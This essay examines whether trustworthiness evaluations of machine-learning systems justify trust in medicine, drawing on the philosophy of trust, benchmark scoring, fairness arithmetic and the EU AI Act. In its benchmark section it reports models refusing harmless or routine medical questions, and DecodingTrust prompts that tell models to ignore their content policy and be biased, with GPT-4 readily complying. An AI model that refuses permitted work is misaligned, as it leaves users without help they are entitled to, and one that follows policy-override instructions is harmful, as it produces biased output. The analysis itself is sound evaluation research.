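# Can Trustworthiness Evaluations of Machine-Learning Systems Justify Human Trust in Science and Medicine?

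## What does it mean to trust a machine-learning system, and when is that trust justified?

Machine-learning systems are programs that turn an input such as an X-ray into an output such as a diagnosis, using patterns derived from examples rather than rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals use them to read scans and to predict which patients will deteriorate. Scientists use them to analyse data and to search for new drugs. The people who depend on these systems can seldom follow how they produce an output, so developers and regulators test the systems. A trustworthiness evaluation is any test or audit meant to show that a system has the properties that make it fit to trust, such as accuracy, robustness (steady performance when inputs vary or someone tampers with them), fairness between groups of people, and protection of private data. Whether a good result gives a particular person good reason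 to trust the system depends a good deal on what "trust" and "good reason" mean.

*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes an approved tool for sorting chest X-rays that makes the question concrete. Scans that the tool classes as normal get an automatic report, and no radiologist looks at them. Those it flags as possibly abnormal go to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, the tool flagged 99.8% of the abnormal scans (its sensitivity) and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones (its specificity).

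Suppose a radiologist sees nothing wrong in a scan that the tool has flagged, and must decide whether the flag justifies a further scan. If one scan in ten at her hospital is abnormal, then out of every 1,000 the tool will flag about 100 abnormal scans and 572 normal ones, so a flag is right about 15% of the time. The tool will clear about 328 scans, of which fewer than one on average is abnormal. The same test therefore gives her strong grounds for believing the tool when it clears a scan, but rather weak grounds when it flags one.

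### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on machines commonly defines trust broadly, as a person's willingness to depend on something for a task when its failure could harm them. A radiologist who lets a tool's automatic reports go out trusts the tool in this sense, since a missed tumour would harm her patient and could lead to legal action against her.

Many philosophers want more than this. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argued that we can go on relying on people after we have stopped trusting them. Her example is a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy there, and count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. They no longer count on anyone's goodwill, and for Baier that was what made it trust. The difference shows when things go wrong: "The trusting can be betrayed, or at least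 let down, and not just disappointed." Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one day they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. (Later philosophers mostly kept "betrayed" and forgot "let down", a complaint that *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* makes at some length.)

Reliance, in this usage, means depending on something to perform as expected without holding it morally answerable, as we do with an alarm clock. Trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", and *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) shows how little philosophers agree on what that factor is. Candidates include goodwill, commitment and responsibility. A patient who trusts her physician relies on the physician's training and also expects the physician to act in her interest. If an X-ray tool misses a tumour, the radiologist can be disappointed in it, but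 she could sensibly feel betrayed only if a machine is the kind of thing one can trust, which is disputed.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2021) keep the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI systems, even though the systems have none. Lee and See (2004), engineers who study automation, instead distinguish trust from reliance in *Trust in Automation*. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, which the attitude guides but does not determine. An operator may trust a tool and still not use it because switching it on takes too long.

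Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, or of the people behind it, that make trust in it deserved. People can easily trust someone who doesn't deserve it. Durán and Pozzi cite the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, though she was not trustworthy. Prejudice can also lead people to disbelieve someone honest and competent.

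When the radiologist says she trusts the tool, she may mean that she trusts the company that built it, the regulator that approved it or the hospital that bought it. Some philosophers hold that trust in AI is always trust in the people and institutions behind it. Jacovi and Miller class this kind of trust as indirect trust between people and leave it out of their account. The distinction matters for evaluation because a test of the tool on Finnish X-rays is no evidence that the company reports failures promptly, and a company with an honest record may still sell a tool that works badly on a particular hospital's scans.

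### Trust contracts and warranted trust

People trust a system with some things and not others. Jacovi and Miller base their definitions on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's idea that trust concerns a commitment. A trust contract states what a person trusts a system to do, on which cases, and what counts as success. A person trusts the system with respect to that contract if she believes that it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that it will not. If she perceives no risk, there is no trust. The system is trustworthy with respect to the contract if it can in fact keep it. For the X-ray tool, "almost never clear an abnormal scan" and "flag mainly abnormal scans" are separate contracts, and the Finnish test suggests that the tool can keep the first but not the second.

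Jacovi and Miller give the example of a classifier that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Nobody would trust it. But if an explanation reveals a pattern in its errors, users can tell which kinds of case it is likely to get right, and they have reason to trust it on those cases even though its overall accuracy has not changed. An average score can therefore be a poor guide to which contracts a system can fulfil. They also treat the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, which range from technical robustness and privacy to accountability, as a list of contracts worth having, each of which requires its own kind of evidence.

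They define warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. Trust is warranted if it would change when someone altered how well the system can keep the contract, and unwarranted otherwise. They also turn this test into an experimental protocol. Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two are correlated. But a radiologist who trusts a tool because of its interface would still trust it if the underlying model broke. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the tool is excellent and never fails her.

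According to Jacovi and Miller, sociologists usually consider trust justified if the trusted person did what they were trusted to do. This standard works poorly in some human cases, since someone fully able and willing to keep a promise may fall ill and break it. Applied to machines, it would count trust in every lucky guess as justified. The causal definition excludes luck and is close to what most people want from justified trust, which is that it rests on good reasons and would change if the system's trustworthiness changed.

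The definition may be too weak, though, because it requires only that some change in the system would affect the person's trust. A radiologist might notice if the tool began clearing obvious pneumonias, but not if its sensitivity fell from 99.8% to 95%, which would make it miss 25 times as many abnormal scans. Her trust would still meet the definition. Her trust would also stay the same if it was based on the Finnish test and the developer later released a worse version that nobody tested.

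Jacovi and Miller name two sources of trust that could connect a person's trust to a system's real abilities. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. The user has to understand how the system actually reaches its outputs, and that process has to match her existing idea of good reasoning on the task. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but following it gives no intrinsic trust to a layperson who doesn't know how an expert would approach the task. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, much as patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence for it can be expert opinion, the system's performance after deployment, or its score on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers.

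Most trustworthiness evaluations support extrinsic trust, which Jacovi and Miller describe as trust in the evaluation scheme. The scheme deserves that trust only if its test cases are correctly labelled and representative, conditions have not changed much since the cases were collected, and a good score implies that the system can keep the contract.

### Calibrated trust

Engineers faced practical problems with trust in automation long before machine learning reached hospitals. Lee and See begin with an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over before it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* likewise failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and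 See call trust calibrated when its strength matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to follow the system when it is wrong (over-reliance), and too little leads them to ignore it when it is right (under-reliance).

If trust and trustworthiness are each simplified to yes or no, there are four combinations. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) presents them in a grid, shown below with the cases above filled in.

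| | The system can keep the contract | The system cannot keep the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The person trusts it | Trust matches: the radiologist lets the tool's clearances stand | Too much trust: the *Royal Majesty*'s crew leave the navigation system alone |
| The person distrusts it | Too little trust: paper-mill operators reject useful controllers | Distrust matches: the radiologist does not treat a flag as a diagnosis |

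Miller labels the two matching cells "warranted", and Jacovi and Miller treat "calibrated" as another word for the same thing. It is useful to separate the two ideas, because the grid records only whether trust matches ability, not the reason for the trust. The radiologist who likes the display therefore sits in the top left cell along with the one who studied the test. Trust can also respond to real evidence and still be too strong, as when someone reads "99.8%" and applies it to the flags. The well-placed distrust in the bottom right cell is useful too, because few systems keep every contract that a user might care about, and such distrust allows people to get some good out of an imperfect system.

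Lee and See add two properties of trust that a yes-or-no grid cannot show. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of ability. The radiologist who would miss the fall to 95% has trust with poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole. Someone who trusts the clearances but doubts the flags has highly specific trust.

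### What "justified" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry distinguishes well-grounded trust, whose object is trustworthy, from justified trust, which is rational. Alemi's patients may well have had justified trust that was not well-grounded. The entry also distinguishes two ways trust can be rational. Trusting emergency room staff can be rational because it keeps a frightened patient calm, whatever the staff are like. Trust can also be rational because there is reason to think the trusted party will do what it is trusted to do, and a test result can supply only this second kind of reason.

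Philosophers disagree over whether people must have access to the reasons that justify their trust. Internalists hold that they must. On Russell Hardin's version, a rational truster roughly estimates how likely the other party is to do what is expected and revises that estimate as evidence arrives. Internalism fits the common view that people ought to be able to defend their trust when much is at stake, as a radiologist facing an inquiry would need to do. But reasons for trust are often too many or too subtle to list. An experienced clinician may have learned over hundreds of cases when a tool tends to go wrong, without being able to say how she knows.

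Externalists look instead at what produced the trust. According to reliabilism, the best-known version, trust is justified if it comes from a process that tends to get things right, whether or not the person can describe that process. This would cover the experienced clinician, as well as a junior doctor who uses whatever tools the hospital provides, as long as the hospital chooses well. The standard objection is that reliabilism demands too little, since someone could stake a patient's life on a tool, be unable to defend that decision, and still count as justified.

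Reliabilism also faces an older difficulty, which epistemologists call the generality problem. The process behind any instance of trust can be described in many ways. The junior doctor is "trusting approved devices", "trusting what this hospital buys" and "trusting an X-ray tool tested in Finland", and these may differ widely in reliability. Reliabilism needs a principled way to choose among the descriptions, and there is no obvious one in medical AI.

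Judging evaluations does not depend on settling this dispute. Both sides require a working connection between the system's abilities and the person's trust, but they disagree about how much of that connection the person must be able to see.

### Four conditions on an evaluation

An evaluation can justify someone's trust in a machine-learning system only if it meets four conditions. It has to measure what that person depends on, and the result has to hold where she uses the system. The evidence has to reach her, or someone she has reason to believe, in a form the recipient can assess. Finally, her trust has to be based on that evidence.

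Different people depend on the same system for different things. A hospital manager may depend on the X-ray tool to shorten the queue, a radiologist may depend on it not to clear abnormal scans, and a patient may depend on it to read her own scan correctly. Sensitivity measures what the radiologist depends on fairly directly, but it hardly measures what the manager depends on. For some contracts, no measurement can show whether the system fulfils them. Jacovi and Miller point out that researchers have several formal measures of fairness, that each captures a different aspect of what people mean by it, and that no system can satisfy all of them.

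Even a well-chosen measure describes only the cases in the test, and the radiologist's cases may differ. The tool may perform worse on other scanners and other patients. Even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its clearances are less reliable where abnormalities are more common. Where one scan in ten is abnormal, about one in 1,600 of the scans that the tool clears will be abnormal. In a clinic where half the scans are abnormal, the figure is about one in 180. Whether a clearance is safe enough to act on therefore depends on the context of use: the task, the patients and the setting.

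Scientists, clinicians and patients differ greatly in how well they can obtain and weigh the evidence. A scientist can often rerun a test on her own data and argue with the people who designed it. Durán and Pozzi give the example of drug discovery, where an AI system's suggestion must pass pilot studies, clinical trials and independent testing by regulators before it reaches patients. A clinician can read a published validation study but can rarely repeat it. Daily use of a scan-reading tool also helps her less than one might expect, because she learns how often its flags are wrong but never sees the scans it clears, where she depends on it most.

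The X-ray patient never deals with the tool herself and has only the word of the radiologist or the hospital, so any justification for her trust has to come through other people. By contrast, Starke and colleagues also discuss a robotic hand support that stroke patients control through recordings of their brain activity. Those patients are the main users and find out daily whether it works. Jacovi and Miller accept expert opinion as a legitimate basis for trust among non-experts, but warn that an expert who vouches for a system may bear none of the risk. They add that deciding which experts to believe is a matter of trust between people, which no test of the tool will settle.

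A person can have good evidence that a system is trustworthy and still trust it for some other reason. A radiologist may have the Finnish study unread in her inbox and trust the tool because a colleague likes it. Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. If the radiologist would have trusted the tool just as much had the study come out badly, the evaluation has not justified her trust, however careful it was. Externalism already includes this condition that trust depend on the evidence, since it judges trust by what produced it. Internalists have to add it, because a person can have a good reason to trust a system but trust it for a bad one.

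## What do trustworthiness evaluations measure?

In 2019 an expert group that advised the European Commission published guidelines that set seven requirements for trustworthy AI (listed in Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*). People must be able to oversee AI systems and keep their own freedom to act. The systems must be technically sound and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly, and benefit society and the environment. Someone must also be accountable for the systems.

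The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own list of characteristics of trustworthy systems in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. A trustworthy system consistently does what it is meant to do, which NIST calls being "valid and reliable". It is also safe, withstands attacks and failures, protects privacy, keeps harmful bias under control and can be explained, and the people behind it are open about it and accountable for it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness and as the basis for the other characteristics.

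The lists overlap but differ. For example, only the European list includes the environment, and only NIST's has a heading for explainability. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) merges these and other lists into eight groups.

Testers can score some of these properties on the model alone, meaning the trained program without its owner, users or setting. Others are facts about institutions. Most headings cover both kinds of property, and the X-ray tool that clears normal scans without a radiologist is an example.

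| Property | What testers can score on the model alone | What they have to look for elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Errors on scans with known answers | Whether those scans resemble the hospital's own |
| Robustness and security | Extra errors when images are noisy or someone has altered them | Who can get at the software, and how fast anyone repairs it |
| Privacy | How often outputs reveal personal details | How the developer obtained and stores patients' scans |
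| Fairness | Differences in errors between groups of patients | Which patients get access to the tool at all |
| Human oversight | Nothing | Whether a radiologist has the time and authority to overrule the tool |
| Accountability | Nothing | Who investigates a missed tumour and answers to the patient |

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the guidelines' accountability requirement calls for mechanisms that ensure responsibility for AI systems and their outcomes. If two hospitals ran identical copies of the X-ray tool, any test of the software would give both the same result, even if a doctor reviewed the tool's misses every month at one hospital and nobody did at the other.

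Huang and colleagues named eight aspects of trustworthiness for TrustLLM, their 2024 benchmark for language models, but wrote tests for only six because transparency and accountability were too difficult to benchmark. The omission is reasonable, but a total score on such a benchmark does not measure trustworthiness as either official list defines it. NIST also warns that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, and an average can hide a weak one even among the properties tested.

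### From a prompt to a ranking

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first broad trustworthiness benchmarks for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. It tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then six small open models, for toxicity, stereotype bias, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. All eight models are now obsolete, but later benchmarks work in much the same way.

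In the stereotype test, an item is a short statement such as "Women have HIV", and the model has to agree or disagree. Wang and colleagues combined 16 topics with 24 demographic groups and worded each combination in three ways, which makes 1,152 prompts. They ran the prompts under three sets of instructions. The neutral set leaves the model's answer alone, the "untargeted" set tells the model to ignore its content policy, and the "targeted" set also tells it to be biased against the group in question. For each set they calculated the average share of replies in which the model agreed with the stereotype. If those shares are *a*, *b* and *c*, the model's score is

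100 × (1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*) / 3).

GPT-4 scored 77 on stereotypes, which placed it sixth of the eight models. GPT-3.5 scored 87, and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 97.6.

That 77 is hard for a hospital to interpret because very different models could earn it. A model that agreed with 23% of the statements under every instruction would score 77, and so would one that agreed with 69% when told to be biased and with none under the neutral and untargeted instructions. GPT-4 was more like the second. Wang and colleagues found that it showed no strong bias on most topics until instructed to, and that it then complied more readily than GPT-3.5, perhaps because it followed instructions more precisely. A hospital that writes the instructions itself would much prefer this model to one that repeats stereotypes to patients unprompted, but the two could get the same score. The formula also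 counts only agreement, so a model that refused every question or replied with gibberish would score 100.

Wang and colleagues measured fairness by demographic parity, which requires a model to make positive predictions equally often for different groups. Four of the small models scored a perfect 100, while GPT-4, which is far more capable, scored 63.67. A model that gave everyone the same answer would also score 100, whether or not the small models did this, because the formula doesn't measure accuracy.

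A score also depends on how its tests are weighted. The privacy score combines three tests, and the one that checks whether a model reveals email addresses from its training data counts for 40%. A hospital that types patients' details into a model would care more about whether the model repeats information from its prompt, and the test for this counts for 30%.

*CARES* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to medical models that answer questions about images. It has about 41,000 questions on 18,000 images, and its five headings are "trustfulness" (being factual and recognising possible mistakes), fairness, safety, privacy and robustness. One item shows a pigmented patch of skin and offers four diagnoses, including melanoma and an ordinary mole. In a separate test of whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, Xia and colleagues asked each model if it was sure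 of its answer. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, gave a wrong answer and replied that it was sure in 38% of cases on average, compared with 17% for Qwen-VL-Chat, a general-purpose model.

Xia and colleagues consider a model fair if it is equally accurate for patients of different ages, sexes and races. Most of the models they tested did best on patients aged 40 to 60 and noticeably worse on the elderly. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same five headings to test 13 language models on medical questions in 15 languages, but it measured fairness differently. One of its tests gives the model a medical sentence with a blank and counts how often the model fills it with a gender-neutral word such as "they". Another asks whether a rich or a poor patient should get the last ventilator, and gives credit for declining to choose. A model could do well on both tests and still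 give old people worse diagnoses than middle-aged people.

Giving models credit for refusing to answer makes sense when a prompt asks for dangerous advice or mentions a drug that the model cannot know about, but it causes trouble with other prompts. *TrustLLM* reports that some models are so strongly disposed to appear trustworthy that they refuse harmless requests, and Xia and colleagues found that LLaVA-Med refused manageable questions about routine medicine. Ghosh and colleagues test for this excessive caution separately, which seems the right approach, though an overall ranking would again combine that result with the credit for refusing.

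Exact matching works for marking multiple-choice answers, but designers often use another language model to mark longer ones. Xia and colleagues had GPT-4 rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10. Ghosh and colleagues wrote their questions with GPT-4o and used GPT-4o-mini as an evaluator, although it was also one of the 13 models being ranked. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a mental health benchmark, used GPT-4.1 to judge 12 models, including the newer GPT-5.1. These scores measure how a language model judges an answer. They are evidence of trustworthiness only if someone has compared the model's judgments with those of subject experts.

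*SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025), a benchmark for scientific uses, tested seven models for truthfulness, resistance to adversarial prompts, scientific safety and scientific ethics. The general-purpose models scored higher overall than the four science-specialised ones on every dimension. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that medical models made more factual errors than large general ones, so the label "medical" is poor evidence that a model is the safer choice for a clinic.

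Fixed test items also become less reliable over time because they may end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score reflects memory. *TrustLDM* (2026) criticises earlier trustworthiness benchmarks for this and adds that developers can manipulate the leaderboards. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) addresses memorisation with a platform that keeps generating new test cases. However, new items do not change what a test measures, so a formula that rewards gibberish will still do so on new questions.

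### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. Intelligence, unlike height, cannot be measured directly, so psychologists write tests and then study each test's construct validity, which is how well it measures what its makers claim.

A valid test should cover all the important parts of the property it measures, and its scores should predict what happens in real use. A model's scores on medical exams, for instance, do little to predict how well people do with its help. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two further checks, using mathematics as an example. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and should track one another more closely than they track scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). Before treating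 the fairness scores in DecodingTrust, CARES and CLINIC as measures of one property, a hospital would want to know whether they rank the same models in roughly the same order.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well designers of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model then screened out papers that clearly did not qualify, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these, kept 445, and answered a set of questions about each.

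Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were a particular problem for tests of alignment, which often try to measure qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% drew their items entirely from readily available data. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and without these a reader cannot tell whether a four-point lead reflects a real difference or chance. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

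Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam, to illustrate how convenient data can mislead. Students sit AIME without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these questions therefore does not predict how well it handles large numbers.

The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also left out those in specialist journals, which probably excludes much medical work. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The individual percentages are therefore rough, but only a great deal of disagreement would overturn the finding that almost every paper had some weakness.

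Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluation designers should learn from social scientists, who have long had to measure abstract and disputed things. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), divides measurement into four levels. For a fairness test, the background concept might be that a tool should treat patients fairly. The systematized concept makes this precise, such as "the tool misses the same share of cancers in men and women". The measurement instrument is the set of scans and the scoring formula, and the measurements are the results for individual scans. According to Wallach and colleagues, people in machine learning tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument.

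The missing step is writing down the precise concept before building the test, which is when people would normally argue about it. A patients' group may have nothing to say about a scoring formula, but it may well have views on whether missed cancers or false alarms matter more. It can contribute those views only if someone takes this step.

### The values in a fairness score

The step that Wallach and colleagues identify as missing matters more because reasonable versions of fairness can lead to different verdicts. Simple arithmetic shows why the verdicts differ.

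Suppose a hospital uses a tool to decide which patients need a biopsy. In group A half the patients have the disease, and in group B one in five has it. The tool gives each patient a risk score and flags everyone above a threshold. With the same threshold for everyone, it flags 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones in each group. The hospital could also set a stricter threshold for group B. For 1,000 patients in each group, the results might look like this:

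| | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Ill patients flagged | 400 | 160 | 128 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 100 | 160 | 32 |
| Share of ill patients missed | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Share of flags that are right (predictive value) | 80% | 50% | 80% |

With a single threshold, the tool has the same error rates in both groups, but a flag is much less reliable in group B, where half of the biopsies would be unnecessary. The stricter threshold makes a flag equally reliable in both groups, but the tool then misses 36% of the ill patients in group B and only 20% of those in group A.

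No cleverer choice of threshold will fix this. Let *s* be the share of ill patients that the tool flags, *f* the share of healthy patients that it flags, and *p* the share of the group that is ill. Then

odds that a flag is right = (*s* / *f*) × (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

In group A the odds are 4 × 1, or four to one, a probability of 80%. In group B, with the same threshold, they are 4 × ¼, or one to one, a probability of 50%. If *s* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the odds must differ unless the tool never flags a healthy patient or never flags an ill one. Greater accuracy reduces the conflict but removes it only when there are no false alarms.

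The fairness standard in each benchmark implicitly determines whether either threshold counts as fair. CARES uses equal accuracy, which favours the single threshold because the tool is then correct for 80% of patients in each group. With the stricter threshold, it is correct for 80% of patients in group A and about 90% in group B. DecodingTrust uses demographic parity, which neither threshold satisfies, since the tool flags 50% of group A and either 32% or 16% of group B. To satisfy it without changing how many people are flagged in group A, the hospital would have to flag 500 people in group B, where only 200 are ill.

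Moving to the stricter threshold spares 128 healthy people in group B a biopsy but misses 32 more who are ill. Whether that trade-off is a good one depends on how dangerous the biopsy is, how deadly the disease is, and what the hospital owes to patients in each group. NIST says that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, which depends on the values at stake. A designer who picks a fairness formula has already made part of that decision, and a patient who sees only the score will not know what the designer chose.

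### Acceptable risk

Somebody also has to decide how good a score must be, and Laux and colleagues object to the approach in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal banned uses of AI with "unacceptable" risks and required any remaining risks in high-risk systems to be "acceptable". High-risk systems had to pass an assessment before going on the market, and the Commission presented this as a way to ensure that they were highly trustworthy. Laux and colleagues say that the Commission thereby confused whether experts judge a system's risks acceptable with whether the system deserves people's trust.

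Laux and colleagues argue that whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, like the choice of threshold for group B, and that citizens may judge differently from experts. The proposal left most such judgements to developers, who want to sell their products and could in many cases do the checking themselves. Where an outside body did the checking, the developer could choose it and would pay its fee, giving it a reason to be lenient. They also object that the proposal classified systems as either trustworthy or untrustworthy before anyone had used them, because they think trustworthiness has to be maintained through continuing controls, communication and accountability.

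Laux and colleagues wrote before the Act became law and considered only public institutions, so not every detail applies to the final text or to a private clinic. But the broader worry still applies to the adopted Act, which, according to *Beyond trustworthy AI*, sets out to promote "trustworthy" AI without stating any explicit goal for people's trust.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the Act more sympathetically. It describes the Act's risk categories and CE marking, the label that shows a product conforms to EU rules, as proxies for trustworthiness. Patients cannot inspect an X-ray tool themselves, so they depend on others to inspect it and on regulators to oversee the inspectors. On this view, the label need not capture everything that trust involves, but it must come from a process that works, which is roughly what reliabilists require of any source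 of justified trust. This answers the complaint that the Act simplifies trust, but not the complaint about who pays the inspectors, because the label is a good proxy only if the inspection process is reliable.

Similarly, a partial benchmark can still be useful if people read it as a measure of what it covers. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a test of school mathematics, despite signs that some models had seen the questions. They doubted its validity only as a test of general logical reasoning.

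Partial measures are most useful for ruling systems out. If accuracy is necessary for trustworthiness, a tool that misses a third of tumours has failed, whatever its privacy or documentation. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the tool may still fail on something the test left out. A failure counts only if the test validly measures its narrower target, so GPT-4's 63.67 for fairness would be a weak reason to keep it out of a hospital. The X-ray tool's sensitivity of 99.8% is better evidence because it measures what the radiologist depends on, although it leaves out accountability, privacy and fairness.

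## Is it enough to test how a system behaves, or must someone understand how it works?

The X-ray tool's sensitivity measures only what the tool does, so the testers did not need to know how it produced its results. Many people think that nobody should trust a patient to a black box, a system whose workings people cannot follow. Researchers at NIST wrote that explainability is necessary for determining whether a system is trustworthy, and a 2018 editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* called opening up algorithms to interpretation "a necessary first step".

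Shen (2022) quotes both statements in *Trust in AI* and rejects them. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who check their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker gradually learn to trust the device. On this view, trusting a machine-learning system requires evidence of its behaviour, which people can get without looking inside the system.

### Trust as a prediction about behaviour

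Shen treats an AI system as a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. The same input always gives the same output, as long as any random numbers the system uses count as part of the input. A function has no goodwill or integrity, so trusting the system itself means predicting what it will do. Shen mostly sets aside the separate problem of trusting whoever owns or deploys it.

Shen puts Jacovi and Miller's trust contract into mathematical terms. The cases become a data distribution, which also says how common each kind is. What the system is trusted to do becomes a set of tasks, which are computations that measure something about its outputs, and a success test turns the measurements into a pass or a fail. For the X-ray tool, the distribution might be the scans a hospital expects next year, the task might be to count the abnormal scans that the tool clears, and the tool might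 pass if it clears no more than one in 500 of them. Its trustworthiness is then a probability:

*P*(the system passes the contract | the evidence).

This is a subjective probability, so two people with different evidence can reasonably arrive at different figures for the same tool.

The evidence consists of what Shen calls behavior certificates, each of which pairs a fact about the system with a conclusion about how it will behave. Some come from running the finished system, such as "it missed two abnormal scans in 1,000, so it will miss about 0.2% of scans like these". Others come from its design. For example, an image classifier trained on rotated copies of its pictures will probably cope with rotated pictures in use.

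Shen grades certificates from 1 to 5 on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether it is relevant to the contract, and whether people can understand it. A mathematical proof may score 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance and for how well laypeople can understand it. A test on data held out from training may score 4 on all three. Developers of early medical models often tested them at one hospital and concluded that they would work at another. The evidence in such a certificate is sound, but the conclusion is wrong.

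A person's access to the system limits how much of this evidence she can gather. Shen distinguishes four levels of access, illustrated here with the X-ray tool.

| Level | Access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know that the system exists | A patient whose scan the tool cleared without anyone telling her |
| 1 | Knows about it and sees some inputs and outputs | A radiologist who receives the flagged scans |
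| 2 | Can run it at will on any data | A hospital that tries the tool on its own archive |
| 3 | Can run it and see how it reaches its outputs | An engineer whose version is simple enough to follow |

Shen argues briefly that level 2 is sufficient and that interpretability, which begins at level 3, is not necessary. On Shen's account, assessing a contract means estimating or inferring how the system will behave under it, and someone at level 2 can gather evidence about that by running the system on any data and any task.

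The argument that level 2 is also necessary applies to complex models. Shen accepts that people can sometimes judge a simple model against a simple contract just by reading it. But as programs grow, programmers stop relying on reading the code and run tests instead. Doctors likewise want a trial of a new drug, however good the theory behind it. Shen also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can work out from a program's code how it will behave. This supports testing less than it seems to, because no finite number of runs can establish what a program will do with infinitely many inputs either. The comparison with drugs is more persuasive.

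### How many cases are enough?

The sufficiency argument is valid, but largely because of its definitions. It defines trustworthiness as a probability given some evidence and level 2 as the power to gather that evidence, so level 2 allows someone to assess trustworthiness. The argument does not show that they can gather enough evidence to reach a useful answer. Shen concedes that the effort can be enormous in practice and that small samples leave wide margins of error.

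A little statistics shows how enormous. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases and that a tester draws *n* cases at random. The chance that she sees no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If she does see none, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the limit is roughly

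*p* = 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 3,000 cases means that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases needed | Scans needed if one in ten is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |

The last column matters to the radiologist because the tool can miss something only when a scan is abnormal. Someone also has to establish the right answer for all those scans. The table assumes that the tool never fails during the test. If it fails once, the number of cases needed in the bottom row rises from 300,000 to about 474,000.

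In Shen's terms, the rule means that for a person who starts with no view about the failure rate, 3,000 failure-free cases give a probability of about 95% that the system meets the contract "fail at most once in 1,000". Shen recommends starting out pessimistic, because models often learn shortcuts, which are patterns that work on the training data and fail elsewhere. Someone who starts out pessimistic needs more failure-free cases to reach the same probability.

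The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the contract's distribution, so ten scans of one patient don't count as ten cases. Even with ideal sampling, the limit applies only to the average failure rate. If 1% of patients have an unusual anatomy, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them, and no failures among 30 is compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. A tool could therefore have an excellent certificate and still be dangerous for those patients.

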